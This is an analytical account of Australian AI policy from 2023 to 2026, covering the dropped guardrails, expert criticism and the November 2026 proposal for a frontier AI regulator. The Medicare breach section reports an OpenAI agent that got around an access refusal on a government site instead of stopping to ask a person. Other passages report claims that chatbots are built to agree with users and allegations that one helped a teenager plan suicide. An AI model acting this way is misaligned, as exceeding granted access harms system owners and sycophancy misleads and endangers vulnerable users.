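The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, the plan's safety chapter, argued that Australia already had strong laws, most of them technology-neutral, on matters such as consumer protection and online safety. It said that regulators knew their sectors and were best placed to judge how AI was being used there, and that building on their work would give businesses certainty and let the government respond to particular harms as they appeared. A Treasury review had found that consumers had the same protection when they bought AI products as when they bought anything else, and had identified only "minor opportunities"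 to clarify the rules. The government also listed work in progress on privacy, copyright, health care and medical software, and promised that it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary.

The economic argument came largely from the Productivity Commission, the government's independent adviser on economic policy. In mid-2025 it advised pausing the guardrails and using AI-specific regulation only as a last resort, so that Australia would not fall behind. The government went further and abandoned them. According to a notice IAPP found on the guardrails consultation page, responses to the proposal also helped shape the new plan. Those responses had been divided, so they did not by themselves point to dropping the guardrails.

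American pressure may have contributed to the end of the guardrails plan. *Australia's official plan for AI safety* (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, 2026) notes that the guardrails fell out of favour as Trump's second presidency began. The industry association's complaint shows that American companies wanted the plan dropped, but no known document shows that the complaint changed the government's mind.

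In July 2026, Charlton made the clearest positive case for using existing regulators. He said it meant "faster rules" because they already understood their sectors and parliament could strengthen their powers where needed. Javaan Chahl, an engineer at the University of South Australia, had offered another argument in the Science Media Centre's *National AI plan shifts away from 'mandatory guardrails'* (2025), a collection of experts' reactions. He thought it almost impossible to define AI precisely enough for a court without also covering ordinary software. The Allens Hub had made a similar point about definitions in 2023.

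### Walsh, Keay and Pearson on what the plan lacked

Walsh wrote in the same collection that the plan "says all the right things but lacks ambition and commitment". He contrasted A$48 billion of public and private investment, promised to Britain's AI sector within a month, with "just $30 million" for the Australian safety institute.

The comparison is misleading because one figure covers an entire industry, including private money, while the other is the four-year public budget of a single branch of a department. Dividing them gives a ratio of 1,600 to 1, a hundred times the funding ratio between the two countries' safety institutes. Private investment alone gives a very different picture. When Ayres launched the plan, he spoke of private projects in Australia that "could scale up to more than $100 billion", over twice Walsh's British total. That figure is no firmer than Walsh's, since it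 is what companies might eventually spend.

Walsh's argument was stronger when he turned to particular programs. He listed about A$1 billion for a British fund to invest in AI start-ups, A$500 million for computing power and A$250 million for science using AI, and asked where the Australian equivalents were. Adjusted for Australia's smaller population, the three items would still come to about A$700 million. The Australian government had offered a special funding round for partnerships between researchers and industry, and was still assessing what computing power the country had.

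Sue Keay, director of the UNSW AI Institute, complained mainly about the lack of computing power. She said other countries had been building it rapidly since at least 2018 and compared Australia to a runner who turns up in thongs and asks for the starting line. The Australian Academy of Science agreed that the plan's only concrete actions on computing concerned data centres. Private construction would not resolve Keay's complaint, because a commercial data centre in Australia does not necessarily give university researchers affordable time on its machines.

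Joel Pearson, a neuroscientist and the UNSW AI Institute's deputy director, was more positive, calling the plan "a solid start". But he thought it had almost entirely missed people's anxiety about jobs, education and identity. He proposed a national program to explain the changes, help people cope with uncertainty and support managers who introduce AI, and said he and colleagues had written a white paper on it. He gave no figures for this anxiety, but later polling partly supports him. ABC News cited a survey in which 68 per cent of Australians worried about losing control over decisions AI made for them. In the same survey, 81 per cent wanted stronger rules for organisations that use AI, which suggests that psychological support alone would not satisfy them.

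Neither Keay nor Pearson mentioned the guardrails in these statements. Of the three UNSW AI Institute leaders who commented, only Walsh objected to the removal of the guardrails. The Science Media Centre presented all the comments as personal opinions, so none is an institutional position.

### Whether existing law is enough

Walsh asked why the government had retreated from regulation that Husic had supported. He expected AI to cause "fresh harms" that existing rules did not cover. As in 2023, he feared a repeat of the late response to social media. "We don't let the drug industry regulate itself," he wrote, and asked why technology companies should be treated differently when their effects on mental health could be as great.

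Consumer law and compulsory online safety codes applied to Australian AI companies, so they were not entirely free to regulate themselves. The comparison with medicines works better as an argument about timing. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it, whereas most of the laws in the government's plan allow a regulator or a customer to act after something has gone wrong. The guardrails would have required tests before release. Charlton used a similar comparison in July 2026, saying that nobody lets an aircraft fly without an airworthiness certificate and that "unaligned" AI should stay out of critical infrastructure. The safety institute he was describing has no power to issue or refuse such a certificate for AI.

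Walsh also asked why Australia did not need rules that were "good enough for Europe". By then Europe was a weaker example than in 2023, because the EU was considering delaying the high-risk part of its AI Act and reducing paperwork for small firms. Still, the European duties would remain in law even if delayed, while Australia had dropped its proposed duties before enacting them.

He did not say which new harms he had in mind, but Dana McKay of RMIT University gave two examples. A company may be unable to remove someone's personal data from a model it has trained, and it can be unclear who is responsible when an AI agent makes a damaging decision. She also worried that people with little technical knowledge would have to prove that a system had harmed them. The CV-scanning tool from the 2024 proposals illustrates her concern, because without the guardrails its developer has no general duty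 to keep the test records that a rejected applicant might need as evidence.

Lyria Bennett Moses, the UNSW law professor who had led the Allens Hub's 2023 submission, took a more favourable view than Walsh. She believed the government had committed to auditing existing law and then making new law where it found gaps. This approach, close to what she and her colleagues had requested, would let the government start from values such as privacy and equal treatment and "build out from there". Her reading was generous, because in the plan's safety chapter the government describes separate reviews in different departments and asks regulators to report gaps to the safety institute, but sets no timetable for a single audit.

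The government's record on amending old laws gave reason for doubt. Rob Nicholls of the University of Sydney welcomed the approach in principle but saw "very little political appetite" to carry it out. Treasury had consulted on a ban on unfair trading practices in 2024, but parliament still had no bill. The ban could have closed the legal gap on manipulative website design that the Allens Hub had identified in 2023. Bello y Villarino and Fraser added that Australian courts had heard almost no test cases on AI in negligence, discrimination or consumer law. Until they do, companies and injured people cannot be sure how the existing rules apply, which weakens the government's claim that relying on those rules gives businesses certainty.

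On 20 July 2026, eight months after the plan, the government itself named several areas for reform in a list of AI safety priorities. They included privacy, safety at work and a digital duty of care, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). The Attorney-General's Department also listed automated decisions by federal agencies, and consumer risks such as shops using surveillance to set prices and AI agents buying things for people. Most of this fits Bennett Moses's approach of repairing the law one problem at a time. The list is also much longer than the "minor opportunities" in the Treasury review would suggest. In November, after an OpenAI agent had breached a government health website, the government went beyond repairs to existing law and proposed a regulator for frontier AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *Australia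 to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

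## Public criticism and the proposed regulator, 2026

The government had planned to follow the temporary AI Expert Group with a permanent advisory body of outside experts. It received 275 applications and chose 12 nominees, then quietly dropped the plan in August 2025. The details came out in February 2026, when documents tabled in parliament showed that the selection had cost A$188,000, Information Age reported. The magazine did not name the nominees, and it is not known whether Walsh applied or was chosen.

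The government's only known explanation for dropping the panel is that it would set up the AI Safety Institute instead, which it announced three months later. This does not fully explain the decision. The A$188,000 was less than one per cent of the institute's four-year budget, and the government had already spent it. The institute also could not match the panel's independence, because its staff are public servants, while outside experts can tell a minister that the Department is wrong without risking their jobs.

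### The National Press Club address

Walsh raised the matter in a speech at the National Press Club in Canberra on 25 February, the week after the documents appeared. He asked why a government would not want independent advice that experts gave "at no cost, and in private". He said the government had ignored "almost all" of his advice, including his view that Australia needed dedicated AI legislation. He and his colleagues from the AI Expert Group would now advise in public, he said, which he expected ministers to find "much more uncomfortable than I will".

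This is the clearest public statement of what Walsh told the government, though he did not say when he gave the advice or whether he gave it through the expert group. Because the advice was private, outsiders cannot check how much of it the government ignored.

Most of the speech concerned regulation. Walsh returned to the new harms he had warned of in December and again said they would need "fresh laws". This time he gave the example of deepfake nudes, which parliament had to pass new laws to deal with. The example shows that old law can leave gaps, but it does little to show that Australia needs an AI act, because a ban on distributing such images targets one harmful act. This is how the Allens Hub wanted parliament to proceed in 2023.

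He then asked politicians what made Australia "so special" that it could enjoy the benefits of AI without the new laws other nations were introducing, a question he said he had never heard answered well. Bello y Villarino and Fraser, who responded to the speech in March, described a more mixed picture abroad. South Korea, Japan and Taiwan had new AI laws, but the EU was struggling to put its high-risk rules into practice, and neither the United States nor Britain had a comprehensive act. Britain is an awkward case for Walsh, who had repeatedly held it up as a model for investment, because it had attracted the money he wanted for Australia without passing the kind of law he wanted.

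Walsh also thought regulating AI would be "a real vote winner". He praised the law that has barred Australians under 16 from holding accounts on the main social media platforms since December 2025. He feared he would be back in three or four years to say that politicians had ignored the warnings and sacrificed another generation to the profits of big technology companies. The age limit is good evidence that Australia can impose rules on American companies, but, as Walsh argued, it came long after the harms it addresses.

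Bello y Villarino and Fraser explain the difficulty with acting sooner, which the technology scholar David Collingridge described almost 50 years ago. While a technology is new, rules are easy to change but nobody can foresee which ones it will need, and by the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive. Walsh in effect answered that chatbots were already past the first stage, because people could see the harm.

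His main evidence was the case of Adam Raine, an American 16-year-old who died by suicide. Raine's parents are suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They allege that the chatbot gave him information about suicide methods and helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI rushed the model to market without adequate testing. Walsh also said that company documents disclosed in the case showed that OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards to keep users engaged. No court is known to have made findings on the family's allegations or Walsh's reading of the documents.

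Walsh also cited OpenAI's figure of 1.2 million people a week whose messages contained explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The figure measures how many people in danger talk to the company's chatbot, but not whether it helps or harms them. Some Australians had written to Walsh about chatbots that confirmed their wild theories and told them they had "cracked the code". He blamed the way companies design chatbots, arguing that they make them agree with users because chatbots that challenged people would earn less.

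Walsh also criticised other companies. According to UNSW's *‘Dangerously unprepared’* (2026), he cited internal Meta documents as showing that a tenth of the company's 2024 revenue, more than US$16 billion, came from advertisements for scams and banned goods. In AAP's *Warning of ‘supercharged harm’ from unregulated AI* (2026), a preview of the speech, he suggested that Meta should perhaps lose the right to trade in Australia if it would not contribute more to the economy. He called it theft to train AI on books (including his own), music and journalism without consent.

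Investment was the main theme of Walsh's 2023 commentary but a secondary one in 2026. By his figures, Canada had put about six times as much into AI as Australia over five years. Singapore, with less than a quarter of Australia's population, had put in fifteen times as much, which works out to more than 60 times as much per person. Walsh wanted Australia to double its spending on all research and development from 1.68 per cent of GDP, which he called a historic low, to about 3.4 per cent. He named South Korea and Sweden, both among the heaviest spenders in the developed world, as countries to match.

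The university publicised the speech but attributed the views to Walsh, one of its professors, and did not mention the UNSW AI Institute.

### How ministers responded

No direct reply from a minister has been found. The closest is a speech Charlton gave to business economists the day before. He criticised hands-off regulation as "lazy Liberal laissez-faire", a jab at the opposition Liberal Party, and warned that under it Australia would "rent the platforms, import the intelligence, and export the profits". He wanted Australia to build its own AI. Walsh agreed, but said this would happen only if the country had the people, data and computing power.

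The two men held similar views on local industry, and Walsh had made much the same argument about "adopters" in 2023, but they differed over law. Charlton had said elsewhere that "regulatory certainty" was an important insurance policy. Bello y Villarino and Fraser used this point to criticise the government, citing the abandoned guardrails and several unfinished reforms. They also counted at least 21 state and federal policies on AI use within government alone.

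On 1 April, five weeks after Walsh's speech, the government formally responded to the 2024 Senate inquiry. The inquiry's *Final report* (Parliament of Australia, 2024) had recommended a law that expressly treated general-purpose models as high-risk. The government took more than 16 months to respond. It organised the overview of its response (Australian Government, 2026) around opportunity, shared benefits and safety, and gave the safety section the same title as the safety chapter of the National AI Plan.

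By the middle of the year the government was moving back towards legislation. In July it announced an Office of AI and a set of "Australian Standards for AI", promising to protect creative workers and set clear rules for data centres, according to Gupta's *New Australian Standards for AI promise creative protections and datacentre rules* (2026). Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards* (2026) reported that in September Prime Minister Anthony Albanese joined the leaders of Finland, Norway, Canada, Singapore and the European Commission in calling for AI to remain under human control, and that legislation on the risks of AI was under way.

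### The Medicare portal breach

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government website with figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was testing the agent by having it research public spending on medicines. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach*, OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate statistics and file names, and that the company had no indication that anyone's personal details had been accessed. The information the agent took has since become public.

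In The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026), Chetan Arora, a software engineer at Monash University, explained what went wrong. He said OpenAI had given the agent a vague goal and no firm instruction about when to stop. When the website refused it access, the agent looked for a way around the refusal instead of stopping to ask a person.

OpenAI did not tell the government until September. Arora said the warning went to a generic inbox, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) found delays in Canberra too. Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026) reported that OpenAI apologised for the breach and its slow response, named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed, and set up a local taskforce. The Associated Press described the breach as the first of its kind and said it was unclear whether any Australian law had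 been broken.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) opened a rapid review on 24 September, with the AI Safety Institute among the bodies taking part. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* covered reporting duties, the obligations of AI companies and whether existing offences and penalties were enough to deter such incidents. The government had said publicly in December 2025 that existing law was largely adequate, and it was now asking whether this was true for a case that the law did not clearly cover.

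### Walsh and the parliamentary committee

Parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August, before the breach became public (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, *From patchwork to playbook*, 2026). On 6 October the committee questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, in Sydney. Kwon apologised again and said staff could now stop a model's training if the model used the internet in ways it was not supposed to. He also said OpenAI would support compulsory reporting of similar incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

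Walsh criticised the questioning in an article for The Guardian the next day, writing that it was "disappointing that the committee didn't lob a few harder questions" at Kwon. A week later The Point, a website run by the Australia Institute think tank, published an opinion piece asking in its title whether the inquiry was "an exercise in scrutiny, or a corporate sales pitch".

Walsh's hearing before the committee on 21 October turned awkward. Brookes reported in *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (2026) that the deputy chair, Liberal senator Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why Walsh had not given the committee the tough questions he thought it should have asked. Duniam had a practical point, since questions sent on 5 October would have been more useful than a complaint published on 7 October. But preparing questions for a witness is the committee's job, and Walsh had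 said in February that he would give his advice in public.

Walsh's recommendations to the committee have not come to light, but they came too late for its early advice, which it had sent to Albanese in a letter on 12 October. The committee wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia. The letter caused a dispute when one senator raised concerns about interference and the government was accused of vetting it, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026).

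### The November proposal

On 10 November Albanese announced that the government would legislate safety and security standards for every frontier AI company operating in Australia, and create a regulator to enforce them. Companies would have to:

- allow independent evaluation of their models
- identify and manage serious risks
- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
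- quickly notify the government of incidents, including "misaligned" behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions
- make continuing disclosures about their safety and security frameworks, according to White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*.

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments and that the regulator could impose "significant penalties". The government had not said how large the penalties would be. The arrangement would separate testing from enforcement. It would also legally oblige companies to let somebody examine their models, an obligation the safety institute had previously been unable to rely on.

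Albanese also released the rapid review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, but he did not release the full report, apparently for national security reasons. One recommendation was only to consider criminal penalties for "egregious" breaches of the rules, so accepting it does not commit the government to introducing such penalties. The review also suggested a new offence for a company whose model causes harm that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent.

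The proposal revives some of the 2024 guardrails but covers far fewer organisations.

| | Guardrails proposed in 2024 | Proposal of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
| Which AI | Uses that could seriously affect people, plus all general-purpose models | The most advanced models |
| Accountability | Publish who is responsible and how the organisation will comply | Continuing disclosure of safety and security frameworks |
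| Risk management | Throughout the system's life | Identify and manage serious risks |
| Security and data | Secure the system; check and disclose data sources | Security controls at every stage; no data duty reported |
| Testing | Tests before release and a conformity assessment, with the assessor undecided | Independent evaluation by the AI Safety Institute |
| Human control | People must be able to step in and reverse decisions | No equivalent reported |
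| Telling the public | Disclose AI decisions and AI-generated content | No equivalent reported |
| Complaints | A way for affected people to challenge outcomes | No equivalent reported |
| Supply chain | Developers and deployers share information | No equivalent reported |
| Records and incidents | Keep records; report serious failures to the developer; tell the government about training very large models | Notify the government quickly of incidents |
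| Enforcement | Three options, one of them an AI Act with its own regulator | A new regulator with penalties; criminal offences under consideration |

The newer proposal suits the Medicare breach better than the 2024 guardrails do. Under the guardrails, deployers would have reported serious failures to the developer, but OpenAI was running its own unreleased model, so it would have been reporting to itself. The guardrails' conformity assessment was also due before a system went on the market, and this model had not been released. The newer proposal addresses both problems with a duty that begins during development and requires a report to the government.

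The proposed regulator would do much less for a job applicant whose CV is rejected by a supermarket's AI tool. The supermarket is not a frontier AI company, and the firm that built the tool usually is not either. Even if the tool ran on a frontier model, the new duties would fall on that model's developer, and nothing reported so far would give the applicant an explanation or a way to complain.

Several of the harms in Walsh's February speech may also fall outside the proposal. A model that agrees too readily with a distressed user might be doing what its training encouraged, so a company could argue that there was no misaligned behaviour to report. A separate bill, the government's draft digital duty of care, would require social media companies to protect children from harmful content. Scams and the use of copyright works are also matters for other laws.

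### Doubts about the proposal

Walsh had asked for an AI-specific law, and the government now proposed one. No comment from him or the UNSW AI Institute on the proposal has been found.

Other experts welcomed the proposal but found gaps. Arora called it "a genuinely good first step", but pointed out that the government would learn of a breach only after it had happened. He wanted every deployed agent to have written limits on what it may do alone, what needs a person's approval and what it must never do. It would also have to stop as soon as a system denied it access. Before using the most powerful agents, companies would have to justify why the task needed an autonomous system. These requirements would have addressed the cause of the Medicare breach more directly than anything on the government's list. However, written limits work only if the agent follows them, so someone would still have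 to test that it does.

Geoff Webb, also of Monash, wanted the law to state that those who create and deploy AI systems are legally responsible for what the systems do. The suggested criminal offence would cover only developers who had failed to take reasonable steps.

The Australian Computer Society (ACS) doubted that the government had the staff. Its chief executive asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" and wanted set standards for anyone who tests high-risk models or investigates serious incidents. Walsh sits on an ACS committee, but the statement was the society's, not his. The question is fair, because the government set the AI Safety Institute's small budget before proposing this role for it, and no increase has come to light since. Independent testing could achieve little if a small team has to evaluate every frontier model on a company's release schedule.

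The timetable is also uncertain. An AI-generated summary on The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) gave 2027 as the start of the new laws, but no date for a bill has emerged since the November announcement. The joint committee's final report included the regulator among more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, published on 24 November. The committee also proposed a new parliamentary committee to monitor AI, and payment for Australian creators whose work trains AI models. None of these recommendations, including the regulator, had become law by early December.
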